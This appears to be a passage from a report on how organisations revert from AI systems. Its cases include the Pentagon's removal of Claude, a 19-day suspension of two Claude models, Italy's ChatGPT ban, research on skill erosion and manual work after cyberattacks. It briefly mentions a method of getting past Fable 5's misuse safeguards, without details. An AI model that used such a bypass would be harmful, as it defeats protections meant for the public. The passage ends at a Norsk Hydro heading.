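The time taken to halt a system can be measured from the start of the fault or from the first warning. Knight stopped its faulty trading about 45 minutes after it began, but more than two hours after the first warning e-mail, at 8.01 that morning. A firm should record both intervals, because a fast off switch is of little use if nobody notices that it is needed.

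The insurer can estimate its unfinished claims without switching the system off, by multiplying the number that arrive each day by the average number of days each takes to settle. If 1,000 arrive daily and each takes three days, about 3,000 will be in progress at any moment. If the remaining staff can settle 150 a day, they would need 20 working days to clear that backlog, even if they took on no new claims.

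The share of dependencies found is an upper limit, because a test can miss some. The test in the table exposed six connections that nobody had listed, but a test in May would not have detected a program that runs only at the end of the financial year.

Tests carry risks of their own. In October 2011 Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery test, and one trading desk mistakenly continued using that data to generate live quotes on Monday morning. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million. A revocation drill should therefore begin with a small share of the work and end with a check that everything has returned to normal.

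None of the four measures gives the reversion time. Suppose a second insurer uses the same claims system but has kept its forty assessors practised in handling claims. Both firms halt the system in eight seconds, and in both the first claim reaches an assessor two hours later. The second insurer is handling its full workload within a week, while the first needs nine months to recruit and train a team. A better switch could cut the first insurer's halt time to one second, but its reversion time would still be nine months.

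## What happened when organisations had to give up an AI model

The first insurer's nine months is an invented figure. Real figures are scarce, because an organisation that is happy with an AI system has little reason to give it up. The best evidence comes from cases where a government forced the change. In 2026 the US military had to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and customers around the world lost access to two new Claude models for 19 days. In 2023 Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks.

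### The order to remove Claude

The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and talks broke down. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them, such as the Pentagon. The same day, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

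As the customer, the Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time, so the case mainly tests the layers below the legal right. By then, Claude, the first AI model approved for classified military networks, was well established. It reached the Pentagon mainly through the data analytics company Palantir (Mathews, 2026) and was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

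The military had not handed Claude many decisions, however. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. It summarised information for people, who then decided what to do. The insurer's claims system has a larger role, since it approves repairs and pays customers itself.

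### What people expected in March

Forecasts of how long the removal would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mainly because people were estimating different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a longer estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Contractors gave the longest forecasts in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

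| Job | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a different model | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Starting to move off the tools in use for operations in Iran | More than a month | Cameron Stanley |
| Recertifying systems that ran on Claude | Months | An unnamed contractor |
| Certifying a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security |

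Certification is slow because every replacement has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Other software also depended on Claude. Maven contained prompts and workflows (automated sequences of tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven.

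Staff had to relearn their work too. People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong and check there. Kahn worried that, just after the change, staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A firm that switches AI systems could therefore miss more errors at first, even if the new system is just as accurate.

Some staff didn't want to change. A contractor told Reuters that career IT people at the Pentagon hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some users delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them bring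 it back quickly.

None of the four layers covers this kind of delay, which arises because employees like the system and expect the decision to be reversed.

Smaller organisations reported moving faster. Within days of the order, Capital Brief quoted a man named Harstrick as saying that defence companies he was involved with were already replacing Claude with another service. The companies had large military contracts to protect, and he said they interpreted the rules very strictly.

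### When the removal was finished

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the remark as referring to the military's classified systems. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

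The original plan was to finish by the end of August. 정 puts the delay at about two months, though 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. Accounts of the deadline differ. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, which TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. The accounts may differ because the six months had more than one starting point. Hegseth announced the supply chain label on 27 February, but the Pentagon said it formally notified the company only on 5 March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

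Michael's 90 per cent is hard to interpret because he did not say what it was a percentage of. To take an invented example, if the Pentagon had 100 systems running on Claude and had moved 90 of them, but the other ten handled half of all the queries, it would have moved 90 per cent of its systems but only 50 per cent of its work. The last systems are also likely to be the hardest to move, since people tend to start with the easy ones.

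The date on which the removal ended therefore depends on the test:

| Test | Date | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Maven runs on other models | "Months" before 10 September, according to Michael | Unknown |
| About 90% of the move is complete | 10 September | 195 |
| The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Claude | 5 October | 220 |
| Staff work as well as they did with Claude | No published date | Unknown |

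By the Pentagon's own announcement, the move took a little over seven months, well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon hurried, and it had a head start because OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. A firm without a willing replacement supplier, or with less influence over the people who certify its systems, may well take longer.

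### The conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. They described it sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, which is the kind of work Maven does.

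Both accounts could be true. Palantir might have changed Maven's standard model in the spring while some users kept older workflows that still called on Claude. Or the use that the BBC's sources described might have been in other classified systems, among the 10 per cent that Michael said had still to move. It is also possible that one account is wrong. A record of every request sent to Claude, with its date and source system, would settle the matter, but the Pentagon has not published one.

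A firm can avoid this uncertainty by choosing its test for completion before it begins. For the insurer, "the new system is live" and "the old system received no requests for 30 days" could be months apart. The second test is better because it also detects connections to the old system that nobody listed.

### Whether the change did harm

Michael said that the move had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

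Both men had reasons to say so. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and the two sides were in court over the blacklisting, which a federal appeals court upheld on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Sankar said in the same interview that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so an account of a painful change would have been bad for sales. Michael had also sounded less relaxed in March, when he described how defence leaders realised that Anthropic was indispensable (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, 2026).

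The people who described harm had interests of their own. Saunders, who told Reuters that the change meant "a loss of productivity", had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. Developers were losing tools and agents they had spent months building. Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), and it was one of hundreds of companies that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon. Most of these complaints also date from March, before the replacements arrived, so they cannot show how well the replacements worked.

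In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This reveals little about what the military lost by giving up Claude, because the official was comparing two whole set-ups. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. A better model inside the same portal would have had the same limits.

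A fair test would have given the same tasks to similar staff before and after the change, and recorded their speed and errors. Neither side has published a test like this. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the Pentagon replaced a widely used model in about seven months without any publicly documented operational failure.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The customer decided to leave in the Pentagon case, but in June 2026 customers lost access to two models without being consulted. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5 to all users and Mythos 5 to a restricted group of partners earlier that week, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

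Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the method was dangerous enough to justify a recall, though the company had a commercial interest in that view. Anthropic still complied and announced the shutdown the same day. Lawfare reported in October that the company had restored both models on 1 July.

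According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Customers had no say in the order or the shutdown. A British insurer would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

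Customers had hours of warning at most, whatever notice their contracts promised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers had an easy fallback. Most had used Fable 5 for only a few days and could return to what they had used the week before. Few could have reorganised their work around the new model or let staff go because of it.

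June 2026 was therefore a mild test. An insurer that had started sending claims to Fable 5 on the Wednesday would still have had its old settings, and its staff would have remembered how the older model behaved. The same order would have been more disruptive after two years with one model. Even in June, any program set to use Fable 5 by name would have stopped working until somebody changed the setting, which is a good reason to keep a second model connected and tested.

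Anthropic apologised for the disruption and wrote that it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is how many people had access to the model, not how many relied on it. No one has published a measurement of customers' losses over the 19 days.

The order also did not apply to other companies' models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would in effect stop all new releases of the most advanced models. Even then, customers could still have used older ones. An order withdrawing existing models from every supplier at once would be a much harder test, because only simpler software or people would be left to do the work.

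### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

Economists have measured the effects of an earlier shutdown. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The ban was sudden and did not affect neighbouring countries, which gave researchers a comparison group.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in a 2023 working paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. If Italian output fell from 10 units to 6 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9, they would attribute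 3 units of the Italian loss to the ban and the other unit to something that affected everybody.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered. They also found a sharp rise in interest in tools for getting round the block, using daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Many programmers may have recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT rather than because they learned to manage without it, and part of the initial loss may have been the time they spent regaining access.

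The result also changed when the two economists extended the study in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The fall of one half is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a firm would lose. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it, so programmers had had little time to lose the ability to code without it.

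In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors compared the share returns of Italian companies with greater and lesser exposure to generative AI. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the more exposed companies' returns were about 9 per cent lower, and the effect was concentrated in smaller and younger firms.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the nine per cent gap doesn't measure lost output. For example, a company worth £1 billion might earn £50 million a year, or about £4 million a month. Nine per cent of its value would be £90 million, more than 20 times what it would lose if the ban wiped out a month's profit. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation. Some of the gap may also have been unrelated to ChatGPT, because a comparison over a few weeks in one small stock market can easily pick up the effects of other news.

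Workarounds complicate the evidence from the Pentagon as well. The official who praised Claude to Vincent paid for it privately and used it at home during the phase-out. An organisation that counts only the use on its own systems would miss this. In a revocation drill, the insurer should check whether assessors are pasting claims into a chatbot on their phones. If they are, the drill will overstate how much they can do without AI, and customers' data will also leave the company.

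### How little of the work went back to people

All of these organisations lost a particular product while other AI remained on the market. The Pentagon moved to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and to some with publicly available weights. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's seven months is the time for replacing one AI product with others, and is little guide to how long it would have taken to revert to working without AI.

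At the Pentagon, Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" and said that the main idea now was to have several. Having several should make it quicker to drop the next supplier, but it may make it harder to go back to working without AI, because staff who can always switch to another model get no practice at doing the work themselves.

In March, Reuters reported one small instance of reversion. An official said staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, because they could no longer ask Claude to do it. Learning anything about reversion from this would require knowing how many searches they completed in a day, how many they gave up on, and how many more trained people they would have needed to finish them all. With those figures, the Pentagon could have calculated its manual capacity share for that task and started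 to estimate its reversion time.

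## Whether anyone in the firm can still do the work

The Pentagon staff who went back to searching datasets in Excel could do so because they still knew how. After a firm has delegated a task for years, it may employ nobody who does. Skill disappears in four ways:

- Unused skills fade. An assessor who moved to the sales department three years ago forgets how to value a damaged roof.
- Experienced staff leave and take what they know with them.
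- Juniors never learn, because the AI system handles the simple claims on which beginners used to practise.
- The firm forgets why its procedures exist. Every water-damage claim above £5,000 gets a second look, and nobody remembers what went wrong before that rule.

Each of these losses needs its own remedy. Refresher practice can restore a faded skill, but it does little for a junior who never learned the skill, and it will leave out any step that the whole firm has forgotten.

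### An accounting firm that went back to spreadsheets

All four happened at a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They found the case by chance while interviewing the firm's accountants about automation in general.

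The task was fixed-asset accounting. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in its accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, and somebody has to track the difference, which can build up for years. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

Specialised software did this work for the accountants from 2008, according to the later paper, and for more than a decade, according to the earlier one. An accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, filled in a copy of the tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. One accountant, whom the study calls Sue, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

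In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system because they wanted one system for everything. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel, and they struggled. Sue had forgotten how to do them. Two colleagues, Amy and Mary, had joined at about the time the old software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. The one accountant the firm had relied on to keep up with the rules and teach the others disliked the decision and soon left.

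The fourth kind of loss took longest to surface. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, and the accountants did not know it had to be done. During the changeover, the firm had left this function out of the new system as a "luxury feature". Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier to trace the errors.

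The software worked so well that nobody had noticed the loss of skill. The tax agency had stopped sending back reports because of mistakes, and the same staff could do more work. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. They sent its reports to the agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. The firm encouraged them to attend outside training but did not require it, and never tested what they knew. When a director who understood the subject asked where some figures in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the software's report.

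To recover, the accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and used old client records to work backwards from the software's results to its method. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory, and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then automated some of the repetitive steps again, but expected its accountants to understand the whole task.

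Recovery took around two years for one specialised task, at a firm that had kept most of its accountants and could hire experts from its old supplier. The insurer has neither advantage. The evidence is what 16 people remembered in 25 interviews, and only three of the people interviewed for the first study had used both systems. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. The software was also much simpler than a modern AI model. But the outside consultants found and fixed the errors, so the evidence for the loss of skill doesn't come only from the accountants.

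### Why people stop learning

Amy often stopped listening in training sessions because the software would apply any new rule for her. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that this can be a sensible response. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the principal an AI that investigates on her behalf. E is now the AI's chance of finding out what each project is worth, and e is the employee's chance, which rises with effort. The employee gets b from their favourite project and β·b from the one the AI would pick, where β is at most 1.

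If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge counts only when the AI has found nothing, so one more unit of e is worth (1 − E)·b to the employee. If the employee has the final say, their knowledge always counts, and one more unit is worth (1 − β·E)·b, which is at least as much.

Suppose b = 1, β = 0.5 and effort costs e²/2, so the employee chooses e equal to whichever of those values applies. With E = 0.8, the employee learns the answer 60 per cent of the time if the employee has the final say, and 20 per cent if the AI has it. If the AI has the final say and the firm replaces it with a better one, with E = 0.95, the employee learns the answer 5 per cent of the time.

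When employees pay less attention, the firm can lose even before it tries to take back a decision. Suppose the firm's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 90. Without an AI, the employee always finds the answer, and the firm earns 90. With an AI that decides and has E = 0.8, the firm earns 80 from the AI's choices and 3.6 from the employee's, or 83.6 in total. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, because people then keep paying attention.

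Like the original, the model leaves out the loss of skill over time, so it understates the damage. It also assumes the firm does not reward effort directly. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey says organisations need to change how they motivate people once AI does part of their jobs. The insurer could, for example, pay reviewers a bonus for each mistake they catch.

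Checking can also stop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI and check the result, or pass it on unchecked. In the main example, the worker gets the task right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing the task by hand counts as a loss of 2, doing it by hand is worth 2.5 on average, while passing it on unchecked takes no effort and is worth 3.1. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors will therefore delegate everything without checking, even though the AI is less accurate. The firm has more at stake, and its payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

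The worker's gain or loss is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate all of them or none. A slightly better AI can change the best choice from none to all. If real workers behave like this, an assessor could go from deciding every claim unaided to delegating them all within a few weeks of a software update, and the earlier trend would give the firm little warning.

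### What fades and what lasts

Some skills survive long periods without practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and three colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Claims assessment consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking, so an assessor who can still fill in every form correctly may no longer be able to notice that a repair estimate is too high.

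The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to a review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

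The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the study had no comparison group that continued without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed for another reason, such as the season. The review treats the finding as an early signal and found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

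| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor used to the AI's markings may look less carefully on days without them, then readjust once they are permanently removed. The Norwegian results are not enough to test this explanation. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough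 to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

If the dip is temporary, a firm can expect quality to fall after revocation and then recover, but this applies to people who never stopped doing the work. The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, with or without the AI's markings, whereas the insurer's former assessors haven't handled a claim in three years.

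### Learning with the AI switched on

Juniors are harder to study because any damage would be a skill that never develops. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in a randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

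The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin report as 17 per cent, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. They think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill a firm needs most to supervise its AI or take over from it.

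Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who simply pasted in the AI's code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been keener to learn from the start. More than half of all participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so experienced staff can miss out on learning too. If the insurer starts covering electric bicycles after it has delegated its claims, even a veteran assessor will never have decided an electric bicycle claim.

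The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards. Other trials vary in length and result, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. Liu and colleagues (2026), with 1,222 participants, found that people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, though participants who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.

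Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skill across the population, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use do not record what people can do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a larger-scale study of practice, finds a shift in practice style between cohorts of learners that is consistent with AI use, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the shift. For a single firm, the lesson from the trials is that the effect on skill depends on what its juniors ask the AI to do. The firm can influence this, for example by having trainees decide a claim before they see the AI's answer.

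### How fast a firm forgets

A firm can lose know-how even if each employee remembers their own part. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated how quickly this happens from Lockheed's production records for its L-1011 TriStar airliner. Workers normally need fewer hours for each aircraft as a factory gains experience. At Lockheed the hours fell at first, then rose when production slowed, which a model with learning alone could not explain. Benkard's estimates imply that the firm lost about 4 per cent of its accumulated production experience every month, or 39 per cent a year.

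At that rate, a firm that stopped doing a task would have half its experience left after 17 months and 23 per cent after three years. These figures are only a rough guide for an insurer, because building an airliner involves thousands of people whose work has to fit together, and Lockheed was hiring and laying off workers as orders changed. A small team of claims handlers with little turnover might forget more slowly, though the firm would lose their experience immediately if they all left on the same day.

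Written procedures slow this kind of forgetting only if they give reasons. Suppose the insurer's manual says that water-damage claims above £5,000 need a second look. A new assessor can follow the rule without knowing that it dates from a series of frauds by one plumbing contractor, and would then not think to apply it to a suspicious claim for £4,800. If the AI system has learned the pattern from old decisions, it may keep catching such claims for years without anyone at the firm knowing why. At the accounting firm, staff could not ask for the missing allocation function because they did not know what the software had been doing.

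### Hiring the skill back

A firm that needs assessors can often hire some, so a manager might answer that none of this matters much. The accounting firm hired the supplier's consultants, and some firms have called back retired staff after cyberattacks. Keeping forty people in practice for an emergency that may never come would cost more than using a recruitment agency.

Whether this works depends on how many trained people remain outside the firm. Imagine a country with 20 insurers, each employing 40 assessors. If one insurer delegates claims assessment to AI and later changes its mind, it has to find 40 people in a trade of about 800. It may have to pay more than before, but it can probably hire them within months.

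Suppose all 20 insurers delegate, nobody trains new assessors, and 10 per cent of the remaining assessors retire or change careers each year. After ten years about 280 are left, and most of them will have done other work in the meantime. One insurer could still find the 40 it needs. If all 20 tried to revoke at once, they would compete for those 280 people to fill 800 posts. Collective revocation may be easier to afford, but it makes experienced staff much harder to find.

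Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this shrinking supply of experts in a model of the whole economy. People become experts by doing routine work first, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the number of experts later. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them, so firms have less reason to employ the experts who remain.

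This argument is theoretical, and the evidence for it is still thin. Fan cites studies that found less junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. Hiring fewer juniors today may not lead to a shortage of experts in ten years, since some people may train elsewhere and higher pay for scarce assessors would attract more of them. But people who start training when a shortage appears will not be ready for some time, and the firm will have to manage without them until then.

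New recruits also lack knowledge specific to the firm. An assessor from a rival knows how to value a roof but not which contractors the insurer distrusts or what its older policies promised. If each insurer used a different AI system that made slightly different decisions, recruits would know even less about how the firm had treated its customers in recent years. The insurer should therefore allow time for recruits to learn its rules as well as time to hire them, even if they are experts.

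### Whether AI could teach the replacements

AI might also shorten the training. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that compared two versions of a mathematics tutor, built on the same model, among about 1,000 high-school students. Students with the ordinary version did 48 per cent better than a control group while practising, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. The other version gave hints instead of solutions. It raised practice results by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well as the control group in the exam, so the hints seem to have prevented most of the harm.

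Other results are more encouraging. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and found that they improved by almost one standard deviation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-driven practice to speed up training generally, which would partly offset the loss of junior jobs.

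How much time the insurer saves depends on which part of the nine months the tutor can shorten. Suppose the insurer needs three months to recruit, two to teach the rules and four for supervised work on real claims. A tutor that halved the teaching would cut the total to eight months. One that also halved the supervised work, by letting recruits practise on hundreds of old files, would cut it to six. Recruitment would still take three months, because the tutor could not make candidates apply sooner or shorten their notice periods.

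Whether AI can help retrain staff also depends on why the firm is revoking. If the supplier has doubled its price, the insurer can use another company's model as a tutor. If the insurer is revoking because its AI misjudged some kinds of claim, a tutor based on the same model may teach the same mistakes, and the last three years of decisions are a poor standard for checking trainees' answers. If a government has withdrawn every suitable model, there is no AI tutor. A firm that plans to retrain people with AI should keep a set of older claims that experienced assessors decided and explained, so that it can check what the tutor teaches.

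### Measuring the skill layer

To estimate the manual capacity share, the firm first counts the people who can still do the work. The insurer's 15 per cent might come from six former assessors who still work elsewhere in the company and who each decided 25 claims a day when they did the job full time. If they now manage only 15 a day each, the share is 9 per cent. The firm should measure their current speed in a revocation drill rather than rely on old records, and should note which of their present jobs would go undone while they assessed claims.

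The second measure is the quality gap on a blind unaided test, because fast decisions are useful only if they are accurate. The insurer picks 200 old claims for which independent experts have agreed on the right decision. Its staff decide them without AI, and its normal process, which includes AI, decides the same 200. Markers score all the decisions without knowing which were made with AI. If the normal process gets 95 per cent right and the staff 84 per cent, the gap is 11 percentage points. With 200 claims, the margin of error on the staff's score is about five points either way, and a smaller test would be too imprecise to be of much use.

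People may use AI on such a test, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. The insurer could have its staff take the test on computers without internet access.

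The third measure, the time since each worker last did the task unaided, is the easiest to collect, because the firm can often get it from its own records. The firm should list the figure for each person and each type of claim, with a separate entry for "never", because an average would hide the differences. If two people in a team of ten decide claims by hand every week and the other eight have not done so for three years, the average is about two years and five months, though that is true of nobody on the team. Amy and Mary would have had a "never" entry for the harder fixed-asset cases, which would have alerted their managers years before the software was gone. The pilots kept some abilities that they seldom practised and lost others, so this measure shows only where to look for lost skill, and the firm needs the blind test to find out how much has been lost.

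The last measure is the number of months from the decision to recruit a replacement until that person passes the blind test. It depends heavily on how many people can teach. Suppose an experienced assessor can supervise four trainees and training takes six months after recruitment. A firm with ten experienced assessors can train forty people in six months, while a firm with two can train only eight. The smaller group would need a year to train forty if all eight began teaching the day they qualified, and two and a half years if none of them could teach.

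## Working by hand after computer systems fail

Cyberattacks have forced many firms to work without software they depended on, and some have published how much they could still do and what it cost them. Most of this was conventional software rather than AI, used to store orders, track stock or control equipment remotely. The outcomes ranged from Ukrainian crews restoring a power supply by hand in six hours to a British carmaker building nothing for five weeks.

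### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely.

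The companies sent engineers to close the breakers by hand, and every customer had power again within six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, it had reconnected them all by 6.56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began.

The computers took far longer to recover. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually. Six hours is a real reversion time because manual operation carried the full load while the automated system was still down. Manual operation was less safe than the system it replaced, since SANS warns that running a grid without central control adds risk.

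### Norsk Hydro, 2019

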